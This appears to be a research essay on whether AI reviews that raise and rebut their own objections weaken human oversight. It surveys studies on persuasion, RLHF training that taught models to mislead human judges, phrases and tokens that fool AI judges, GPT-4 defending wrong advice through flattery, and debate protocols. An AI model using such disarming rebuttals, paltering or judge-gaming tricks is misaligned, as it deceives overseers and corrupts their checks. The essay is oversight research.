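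Both reactions are understandable, because repeated work on the same sum could be careful checking or a sign of difficulty. One participant interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) looked for errors in the repetitive parts of a trace, taking repetition as a sign of difficulty. But participants also had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the reasoning contained self-corrections. A self-check could therefore draw attention to a weak point while making the argument around it harder to follow. Readers may not realise this, since *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that the formats people preferred weren't the ones that helped them most. People detected and located errors better in simpler step-by-step traces.

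The ReTrace experiment provides little evidence about catching errors because its questions were easy. One asked for the number of years between two events in a short passage, which is much easier to check than whether code is missing a permission check. People judged the AI's answer correctly in 50 of 54 cases, which left almost no room for self-checks to help or hurt.

Doubts in a trace also differ from the objection in the billing review because they come before the final answer and could have changed it. If the trace accurately records how the model reached its answer, a reader has some reason to count those doubts as checks. An objection added after the verdict deserves less credit. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read traces accepted more of the AI's answers than people who saw only the answer.

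### Confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured scrutiny more directly in *Critical or Compliant?*. They gave each of 800 people a picture, a short description, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning and judgement about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. People said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the judgement, and whether they would trust the system to make similar ones.

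The table adds d' for each kind of flaw, treating reports of errors in sound reasoning as false alarms.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | d' | Average trust (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.22 |

People detected missing steps about half as well as they detected contradictions or invented details. The missing permission check in the billing example is also an omission.

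People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23). Those who reported an error in flawed reasoning rated their trust at 1.99 on average. Noticing the error may have lowered their trust, but people who already distrusted the system may also have looked harder for errors.

The researchers also worded each piece of reasoning in a hedged ("perhaps", "might"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt") tone. People reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone had no clear effect on agreement or stated trust, so stated trust was a poor guide to how critically people read.

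It is less clear that confident wording made people worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. The percentages for tone average 46%, but people reported errors in about 58% of flawed reasoning, so the tone percentages seem to include sound reasoning too. Some of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms, which would reflect a change in people's criterion for reporting errors. That probably isn't the full explanation, because Park and colleagues found that tone had the largest effect when steps were missing.

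An answered objection begins tentatively ("two requests might arrive at the same moment") and ends firmly ("the lock prevents this"). If readers respond mainly to the ending, it should have the same effect as confident wording, and they should report fewer problems. If the tentative opening puts them on guard, they could report more. The experiment can't show which happens because each piece of reasoning kept one tone throughout. An open objection has no firm ending, so these results give a reason to expect it to leave readers more critical than an answered one.

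The researchers also asked AI models to find the same errors. A prompt that explained the types of error raised detection of missing steps from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms. A prompt aimed at missing steps raised it to 90%, but the models then also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning. The human readers got only the general question, so the experiment doesn't show whether explaining the error types would have helped them too.

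### Explanations that explain away contrary facts

Ordinary AI explanations sometimes answer objections without labelling them as such. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also read an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. For the extreme version, the researchers told the AI to write in the style of propaganda and use logical fallacies.

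The AI answers counterarguments in the printed examples, although none of its instructions told it to. In one example, it predicts that a manager earns more than $108,000 a year. She works only 28 hours a week, which is a reason to doubt the prediction. In the neutral explanation, the AI replies that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. In the persuasive one, it suggests that she may have a high hourly wage, and in the extreme one, it calls her short hours "a strategic choice".

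All three versions explain away the same fact, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of explaining it away. The comparison shows only what happened when the AI defended its prediction more or less forcefully. People who saw only the prediction are a more useful comparison. They followed the AI less often than people who read a neutral explanation, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

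Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately and found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong ones. They hadn't planned that analysis, so the result needs confirming. If it holds up, the explanations made people more willing to follow the AI without making them better at judging when to. But the explanations contained much more than replies to contrary facts, and any of that material could have had this effect.

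Reliance didn't keep rising as the explanations became more forceful. It seemed to taper off with the extreme version, perhaps because people found the propaganda unconvincing. The extreme explanation for a student predicted to pass dismisses any other view as "a baseless attack" on the student's potential. A calm, specific reply may reassure readers more than an obvious attempt to win them over.

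People who read the extreme explanations also took much longer to decide, but were no more accurate. The researchers started timing only after the whole explanation had appeared, so display time doesn't explain the delay. Longer decision times after an answered objection would therefore be weak evidence of better checking, since readers may spend the extra time working out what to make of the explanation.

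### Hedges in real conversations

In experiments, researchers tell participants to evaluate an answer, which may make them more critical than they would be at work. Records of real conversations avoid that problem. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin analysed 368,644 exchanges in which an AI made a claim or recommendation that the user could check, and the user replied. An AI model sorted the replies. In 28.7% of the exchanges, users asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, they carried on without visibly questioning it.

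Users were slightly more likely to question answers that expressed uncertainty. After these answers, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high as after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high, adjusting for topic, answer length, model and position in the conversation. In technical conversations, which are closest to code review, the figures were 1.08 for checking and 0.86 for challenging. Uncertain wording there may lead users to ask a question when they would otherwise have offered a correction.

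Overall, users questioned hedged answers slightly more than unhedged ones, which is evidence against the broad worry that any sign of self-doubt reassures the reader.

But it is weak evidence, because the AI may hedge more on difficult questions, which users would check more often anyway. Suppose the wording has no effect, and users check 10% of answers to easy questions and 20% of answers to hard ones, accepting the rest. If hard questions account for 30% of hedged answers and 20% of other answers, users will check 13% of hedged answers and 12% of the others. The ratio of checking to accepting is then:

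$$\frac{0.13 / 0.87}{0.12 / 0.88} \approx 1.10$$

A modest difference in difficulty could therefore produce the whole association. The adjustment for topic wouldn't necessarily remove that difference, because technical questions range from trivial to very hard.

The records also miss checking done outside the chat. A programmer who opens the code and finds a permissions flaw in the answer may correct the AI in the chat or may never mention it. Biswas and Lin classify a user who moves on as accepting the answer, even if the user tested it first. A user who questions an answer hasn't necessarily checked it effectively either, because asking "Are you sure?" may only produce another confident reply.

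Even a perfect measure of checking wouldn't settle the question, because hedges and answered objections are different. A hedge such as "The lock may not cover this path" leaves a doubt open, while an answered objection such as "You might worry that the lock doesn't cover this path, but it does" raises the doubt and presents it as resolved. Both contain words of doubt, and the study identified uncertain wording from lists of phrases, so it could have counted some answered objections as hedges. If answered objections reduced checking and hedges increased it, combining them would hide part of each effect.

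The results for reasoning traces don't settle the question either. Traces were associated more with users challenging answers than with checking them in conversations that users had shared publicly, but the pattern was reversed in conversations that users had donated. The two collections contained different models and kinds of users.

The wording of an answer may also matter less than who is asking and what they want. In conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most critical tenth of users questioned more than 70% of the answers. An experiment on answered objections would need to separate users' habits from the effect of the text.

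### Disclaimers and offers to double-check

A general warning that an AI can be wrong is even less useful than a hedge for locating possible errors. Researchers in Germany showed 508 people a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

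Many people apparently didn't take in the warning, since 55% failed a question about what they had been told. Excluding them didn't substantially change the results. The study had enough participants to reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, so a smaller effect is still possible.

The study measured people's opinions but not whether they checked the information, so it provides limited evidence about oversight. In the experiment on moral judgements, tone changed how many errors people reported without changing their stated trust. A disclaimer might likewise lead someone to check a fact without lowering their rating of the chatbot. The sunscreen information was also correct, so people who still believed it after the warning weren't making a mistake.

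Disclaimers also differ from answered objections in that they warn about the system in general and leave the reader to find any mistakes, while an answered objection names one possible mistake and rules it out. The disclaimer's failure suggests that readers easily ignore a general warning, but not that they would ignore a specific, reassuring reply.

Offering ways to check an answer can have a stronger effect on trust. In interviews for *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), people who had used an AI tool with buttons for viewing sources, double-checking and comparing results said these features made them trust its output more. One participant felt that tools without such features didn't seem to care whether the information was true. Another took their presence as a sign that someone had thought about reliability.

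This resembles the suggestion that answering an objection makes a check seem finished. A button could reassure readers in the same way even if they never press it. But the buttons also let people do real checks, which would justify some of the extra trust. The interviews don't separate trust people gained by using the features from trust they gained by seeing them.

### When the user raises the objection

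Overseers can raise their own objections instead of relying on the ones an AI chooses, and the AI will usually reply. If the overseer of the billing change asks who is allowed to edit an invoice, the AI might find the missing check and admit its mistake, or it might defend its verdict.

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which asked the AI to clarify or justify its suggestions. At first, GPT-4 responded with more statistics and other information that supported its original conclusion. If a consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned again, it used a wider range of tactics, including claims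 about its credibility and attempts to build rapport.

Some of these replies resemble an answered objection. GPT-4 would apologise for an error and then present it as minor, which acknowledges the criticism while protecting the recommendation. Other replies are harder to classify as manipulation. Supplying figures is a normal response to a consultant who asks for a justification. The figures are a problem if they are wrong or if the AI would have produced equally convincing ones for any brand.

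Walsh reports that GPT-4 defended its suggestions even when they were wrong, but gives no figures for how often that happened or how often the consultants gave in. The study also doesn't compare them with consultants who checked the suggestions outside the chat. It therefore tells us more about how GPT-4 replied than about how its replies affected people's judgement. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may concede more readily.

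The consultants' experience does weaken one reason for optimism. In the earlier example with ten possible objections, 200 of 1,000 answers were wrong, and a colleague raised the right objection to half of those. A convincing reply to the colleague lowered the chance of error from 20% to 11%. But that calculation assumed that nobody could write a convincing reply to a correct objection. If an AI can do so half the time, 50 more wrong answers survive questioning, and the chance of error after a convincing reply is:

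$$\frac{100 + 50}{800 + 100 + 50} \approx 0.16$$

If the AI can always do it, the chance of error is 20% again, and the overseer has learned nothing from asking. Asking about permissions is still worthwhile, because the AI may admit the problem and the question reminds the overseer to think about permissions. But an overseer who gets a reassuring reply should check it against the code.

### Conversation compared with a single message

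Conversation makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. In part of this research, conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written in advance, a difference of 2.9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. With GPT-4.5, conversation was 52% more persuasive, a difference of 3.6 points.

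In a conversation, the AI can answer the doubts a person actually has, whereas it has to guess at them when it raises a self-objection in a written review. That might explain part of the conversations' advantage. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and could contain much more information than a 200-word message, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replying to doubts.

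The researchers contacted some participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o on their opinions remained. An overseer could likewise still be partly persuaded that a change is safe when someone questions it weeks later. The follow-up didn't test inoculation, however, because it measured whether opinions lasted and not whether they withstood new criticism.

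Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated what makes these conversations work. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it, and an AI then argued against it. In the first of two experiments (1,290 participants), the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Conversation | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
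| --- | --- |
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to use no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only removing evidence and argument made a clear difference. The other changes may have mattered a little, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect. It therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit from warning people that an AI is trying to persuade them.

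In a second experiment with 903 people, a single message written for each person's stated beliefs had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, though the estimate was uncertain enough that the two could have been equally effective. Conversation had a larger advantage in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the single message wasn't written for a particular reader. This difference might mean that much of the benefit of conversation comes from answering the right doubts, but the experiments covered different topics and used different models.

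A single reply can therefore have most of the effect of a conversation if it addresses the reader's own reasons. An AI review may be much more persuasive if it happens to answer a worry the overseer already has. In the billing example, the paragraph about the lock would reassure a programmer most if they were already nervous about simultaneous edits.

Answered objections might reduce checking because readers respond mainly to the impression that someone has done a check. If so, a bare "checked" should reassure them nearly as much as a full explanation. In the conspiracy experiments, an AI that said the theory was false without giving evidence or arguments had only about a third of the standard effect. But the researchers measured belief in theories that people already held and had reasons for. An overseer who has no opinion about simultaneous edits might accept a bare assurance much more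 easily.

There is also a small hint of support for inoculation theory, which holds that weak attacks on a belief strengthen it. People who thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak changed their minds less after talking to the AI, while having heard more counterarguments made no clear difference. But stubborn people may just be more likely to call any counterargument weak, and Costello and colleagues found that the statistical evidence for the pattern was inconclusive.

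Facts and arguments matter more than tone or rapport, which is somewhat encouraging because an overseer can check facts. But false claims can also persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A rebuttal that names the file and line containing the lock is easier to check than a vague assurance, but it may also persuade more overseers who never open the file.

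## Does training for approval favour self-objections that disarm the judge?

Training for approval will favour self-objections that disarm the judge if those objections raise the judge's scores. There is good evidence that training can exploit a judge's weaknesses, but only indirect evidence that judges are susceptible to this kind of objection.

### How selection works

The argument doesn't require anyone to intend a misleading review. It goes like this:

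1. An AI system writes many reviews of code changes. Some raise no objection, some raise a weak objection and answer it, and some raise a serious objection and leave it open.
2. A judge scores each review. The judge may be a person or another AI model.
3. Training adjusts the system so that it writes more reviews like the ones that scored well.
4. If reviews with a weak answered objection score higher on average, they become more common.
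5. The adjusted system writes the next batch, and the process repeats.

A small advantage can add up over many rounds. In a simple model of this process, each kind of review grows or shrinks according to how often the judge approves it:

$$s_i' = \frac{s_i a_i}{\sum_j s_j a_j}$$

Here s is the share of reviews that are of one kind, a is the judge's approval rate for that kind, and s′ is the share after one round. Suppose the judge approves 50% of reviews with no objection. Going by the averages from persuasion research, it would then approve about 56% of reviews that raise an objection and answer it, and about 46% of reviews that leave the objection unanswered.

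| Rounds of training | No objection | Answered objection | Open objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| 20 | 45% | 54% | 1% |
| 40 | 8% | 92% | under 0.1% |

The speed is only illustrative, because those averages come from speeches and advertisements. Real training also usually penalises a system for moving too far from its starting point, which could stop the process early. But an effect too small to notice in one review could still shape most of what a system writes. As answered objections spread to wrong answers, they would become weaker evidence that an answer is right.

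The argument rests on four premises:

- The system sometimes writes these objections already, since a judge can only reward what it sees. This is likely. Liao and colleagues found that models write more defensively when a prompt mentions a reviewer's concerns, though mostly by adding caveats.
- The judge scores these reviews higher than reviews with no objection or an open one. Persuasion research supports this for people on average, but the effect varies greatly between messages.
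- The judge has trouble telling whether an answer is right. Otherwise, being right would be the surest way to score well.
- If an AI model does the scoring, whatever raises its scores also sways the people who read the answers later.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out formal conditions for a similar process, in which a bias in people's preferences tilts the reward and the trained model becomes more inclined to agree with its users. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training scheme based on human ratings.)

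### Training that made wrong answers harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model for approval makes people worse at catching its errors. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained another to write programs.

Having people score every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the questions, they tried one model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded those that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

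People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run the code. Each task had 250 questions.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved | Mistaken judgements | Extra approvals of right answers, per 100 answers | Extra approvals of wrong answers, per 100 answers |
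| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | −5 | 11 |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 1 | 8 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 0 | 14 |

The last two columns are estimates, calculated from the changes in total approvals and total mistakes. This works because each extra approval of a right answer removes a mistake, while each extra approval of a wrong one adds a mistake. The calculation assumes that the share of right answers stayed the same, which it nearly did.

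Almost all the extra approvals went to wrong answers. If the judge had only become more lenient, it would have approved more right answers too, so it looks like the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Training defeated people's checks without reducing the effort they put in. On the programs, people spent slightly longer after the model was trained (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test people wrote. On the questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

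When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being right, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval, rather than training in general, made the models more misleading. But the researchers don't list raising and answering objections among the tactics the models learned. Their experiment supports the general argument that training selects for whatever raises scores, but not the premise that answering objections raises them.

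### When the judge can't see the evidence

A later review of the code casts doubt on how large this effect would be in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The system therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the models that scored its answers couldn't have rewarded correctness because they never saw the passages.

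A rerun of one of the three set-ups, based on general preferences, used full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. Another run kept the newer model but cut the passages again. Accuracy then barely rose above chance, though it didn't fall as the reward increased.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two set-ups, although they found that the program had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. They agree that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that this experiment shows little about how strong that incentive is in normal training.

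The original researchers said they deliberately limited the judge's information, because people in a hurry can't check long documents either. Some oversight does work this way. A judge who scores the billing review without opening the code, like a scoring model that never saw the passage, can reward only how convincing the review sounds. If the judge can test the change, it can reward the system for finding the permission hole. Training for approval should therefore favour disarming objections most strongly where overseers depend most on what the AI tells them.

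*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar side effect in another experiment. After training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In one set of tests, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The paragraph about the lock resembles paltering because it is true but makes an unsafe change look safe. Paltering is closer to the self-objection problem than made-up evidence is, because an overseer who checks the paragraph will find it correct.

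### Signs of reflection and AI judges

AI models now do much of the scoring in training because they are cheaper than people, but they can have cruder weaknesses. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model in training ended up writing little more than openers such as "Thought process:", because its AI judge rewarded them even when no reasoning followed. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), two newer judges accepted that phrase on only 1.5% and 3.2% of problems, but one of them accepted a single opening brace on 85%.

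Some AI judges also favour an answer that appears to follow a moment of reflection. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call this superficial reflection bias and measure it with JudgeBiasBench, a set of tests for 12 biases. They showed each judge 500 pairs of answers, with the better answer first. They then inserted "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the two answers and counted how many correct choices became wrong.

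| Judge | Correct choices that became wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% |
| o4-mini | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.7% |

Some of these changes may be noise. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 judgements from right to wrong, but it also changed 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2% of its 4,504 judgements. The rates in the table count only the changes from right to wrong. None of these judges is a recent model.

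The phrase also makes the second answer look like a correction of the first, whereas an AI that raises an objection and answers it keeps its original answer. But if judges give more weight to whatever follows signs of reflection, they could give more weight to the rebuttal too.

Scientific papers are a closer parallel, because their authors often disclose limitations. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) notes that some authors present minor weaknesses and avoid deeper flaws to reduce the risk of rejection. This tactic may work better on AI reviewers than on human ones. In *Are We There Yet?* (2024), Ye, Pang and colleagues compared reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference and found that AI reviews overlapped with the authors' stated limitations 4.5 times as much as human reviews did.

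An author could therefore steer an AI reviewer towards trivial faults. But the overlap doesn't show that the AI reviewers missed more serious faults as a result. Human reviewers may also see no point in repeating what the authors have already admitted. Most of these limitations are open objections, so open objections can misdirect a judge too.

The selection argument also assumes that leaving a doubt open lowers the score. Recent AI judges don't seem to penalise doubt much when they can recognise the right answer. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, paired correct answers in hesitant wording with wrong answers in confident wording. Three judges chose the correct answer 92% to 99% of the time. Fabricated citations reduced this to between 51% and 79%.

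The judges may have known the answers to these factual questions. Wording could matter more when a judge can't tell who is right. A hesitant phrase is also much milder than a serious objection to the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a system could leave a serious objection unanswered without losing points.

### Explanations that make judges more accepting

An October 2026 study by Cai and colleagues provides stronger evidence that ordinary supporting text can raise an AI judge's scores. AI models judged answers about images, and their criterion for flagging an answer rose on average by 0.39 with a plain justification and 0.45 with step-by-step reasoning, without a clear change in discrimination.

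The explanation worked only if it addressed the particular question. Generic text formatted as an explanation made judges slightly more likely to reject answers, and an explanation taken from another question made them much more likely to do so. Arguments that used 41 persuasion techniques were no more effective than a plain justification. A calm, specific paragraph about the lock could therefore sway AI judges a lot, while a bare "checked" may have little effect.

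This kind of shift affects what training rewards. The judges' acceptance rate was 19 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones without a justification, and 17 points higher with a plain one, so training would still reward finding the right answer. But adding the justification raised acceptance by 11 points for right answers and 13 for wrong ones, and a system can add one even when it can't solve the problem.

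The effect was weaker in the proprietary models, and two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Better judges may reduce the training pressure to disarm them. The explanations supported the answers directly, so the study doesn't show whether raising and answering an objection would add to the effect.

### Phrases that move AI judges but not people

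In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues added notes to answers without changing the answers themselves. The note "This response has been carefully revised and professionally refined" raised the average score given by the AI judge Llama-3.1-8B from 5.84 to 6.61 out of 10. A note that the answer was raw AI output that no human had reviewed lowered the average to 5.27. These scores came from an AI judge, and people don't always share an AI judge's weaknesses.

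Favourable notes and wording generally had less effect on stronger judges. The five types that tended to raise scores added an average of 0.24 points with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and 0.02 with GPT-4.1.

For each of four types of note, three computer science graduate students then compared 250 pairs of answers with and without notes, using a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. With the refinement notes, the average rating for overall quality was 2.99. For all four types, the averages were well within 0.3 points of 3, a margin the researchers had set in advance as too small to matter.

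This is good evidence that the notes didn't change how the students rated quality, but the comparison with AI judges isn't quite fair. The students saw both versions together and could tell the answers were identical, while the AI judges scored one answer at a time. It also isn't clear that the students rated the claim of careful revision, because Xu and colleagues discuss this test in terms of the unfavourable notes and give only one set of averages for each type.

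People's indifference to a note claiming revision is a poor guide to how they would treat the paragraph about the lock, because a substantive objection gives them more to respond to. The result is some evidence against the idea that merely saying the work had been checked would reassure them. But a quality rating doesn't measure how carefully people check, just as liking for a product didn't show how sure readers were of their opinions in the experiments by Rucker and colleagues.

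Training against an AI judge could teach a system to write self-objections that make human overseers less critical, even if no person scored its answers during training. Specific, plausible explanations made most of the AI judges more accepting, and supporting explanations often make people more accepting too. An objection that the system raises and then answers can be just as specific and plausible. Text that sways both AI and human judges is a bigger problem than a claim to have revised the work, which overseers could learn to ignore.

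## How does a self-objection differ from an opponent's objection in debate?

An opponent in a debate wins by finding an objection that defeats the answer, whereas an AI system that objects to its own answer does better with an objection it can rebut. The two texts can look alike because both contain an attack and a defence, but an answer that holds up against an opponent has usually passed a harder test. A drawback of debate is that it rewards the opponent for attacking right answers as well as wrong ones.

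### How debate and consultancy work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. Two equally capable AI systems take opposing answers to a question.
2. They argue over several turns in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Each can attack what the other has said.
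3. The judge decides which answer is right.
4. In training, the system that wins gets the reward, so both learn to argue in ways that win.

The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the easiest way to win is to defend the right answer. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a wrong answer when an opponent points it out.

Consultancy removes the opponent, but the judge can usually question the consultant before deciding. When experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback.

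An answer with a self-objection falls between the two, because one party writes both the attack and the defence.

### The billing review with and without an opponent

The billing change has a working lock and no permission check. What the overseer reads about it depends on who chooses the objection.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the objection | What the overseer might read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open consultancy | Nobody, unless the overseer asks a question | The change is safe, and here is why |
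| Answered objection | The AI that wrote the review | Two edits might collide, but the lock prevents it |
| Self-critique | The same AI, when someone asks it to list faults | Several possible faults, perhaps including permissions |
| Debate | An opponent that wins if the overseer rejects the review | Any customer can edit any invoice |

The last row holds only if the opponent notices the hole. Debaters are often two copies of the same model, so the opponent may overlook permissions just as the first copy did, even with an incentive to find faults.

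The research group Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), describes what an ideal debate would reward. The author looks for the answer that best survives the strongest criticism. Write J(a, o) for the chance that the judge accepts answer a after reading objection o and any reply to it. The author picks the answer that makes this chance as high as possible, knowing that the opponent will pick the objection that makes it as low as possible:

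$$\text{Debate: } \max_a \min_o J(a, o)$$

An AI that wants approval and writes its own objection picks both to suit itself:

$$\text{Self-objection: } \max_a \max_o J(a, o)$$

Suppose the judge's chances of accepting each verdict on the billing change are as follows.

| Verdict | Objection about the lock | Objection about permissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The change is safe | 90% | 10% |
| The change is unsafe | 80% | 70% |

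An AI that chooses its own objection does best by calling the change safe and discussing the lock, which wins the judge's approval 90% of the time. An opponent would bring up permissions instead, and calling the change safe would then succeed only 10% of the time. The AI would do better to report the missing check, which the judge accepts at least 70% of the time. So an opponent can change the AI's verdict as well as the objection the judge hears.

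This is a picture of perfect play. Real opponents miss faults, and real judges believe bad arguments.

### Debate and consultancy with human judges

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In Julian Michael and colleagues' (2023) study, the debaters had read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show the judge verified quotations from it, but the judge couldn't read the rest. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in a similar set-up and found that debate helped both human judges and weaker AI judges.

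Part of this advantage may come from the opponent's quotations, which show the judge evidence they can't otherwise see. The overseer of the billing change can open the code, so an opponent there would have to help by showing them where to look.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic airliners and images of black holes, without hiding a text from them. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one and rated their confidence. They then either read a debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, or questioned a consultant over three rounds, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

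The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, but the main comparison between debate and consultancy involves 172 of them.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before | 58.2 | 57.4 |
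| Average confidence after | 67.9 | 73.4 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the small drop after consultancy was not. Consultants changed the minds of 43% of people, compared with 25% after a debate, but they moved people towards the wrong answer about as often as the right one. In the debates, 19 of the 23 people who changed their minds ended up right.

The consultants defended a false statement half the time, so accuracy would be near 50% if people found them equally convincing whether the statement was true or false. Accuracy would be higher with an AI that is usually right. The near-50% result therefore shows that people had trouble telling a good case from a bad one when they heard only one side, even though they could ask questions.

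Consultancy also raised confidence the most, which could lead an overseer to check less. But Carro and colleagues didn't instruct the consultants to raise objections to their own case, so the experiment doesn't show whether such objections would have raised confidence further.

The debate result is encouraging but weaker than it first looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Its final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, since the margin of error with 92 people is about 10 percentage points. Much of the improvement came from people who started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong.

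A separate group of 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Combining several people's answers did better. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident people's votes counted for more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In another experiment, people discussed the question after the debate. Accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), but average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

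Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so debate could add little and might confuse them. This makes the contrast between people and AI judges less clear than the paper's title suggests.

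### When an opponent helps an AI judge

Code is a better test for the billing example because the judge can see everything and still miss the fault. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI systems solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and a weaker AI judge decided whether each solution was right. In consultancy, the judge read the author's defence of its solution. In debate, the judge also heard from a critic that could agree or disagree with the author.

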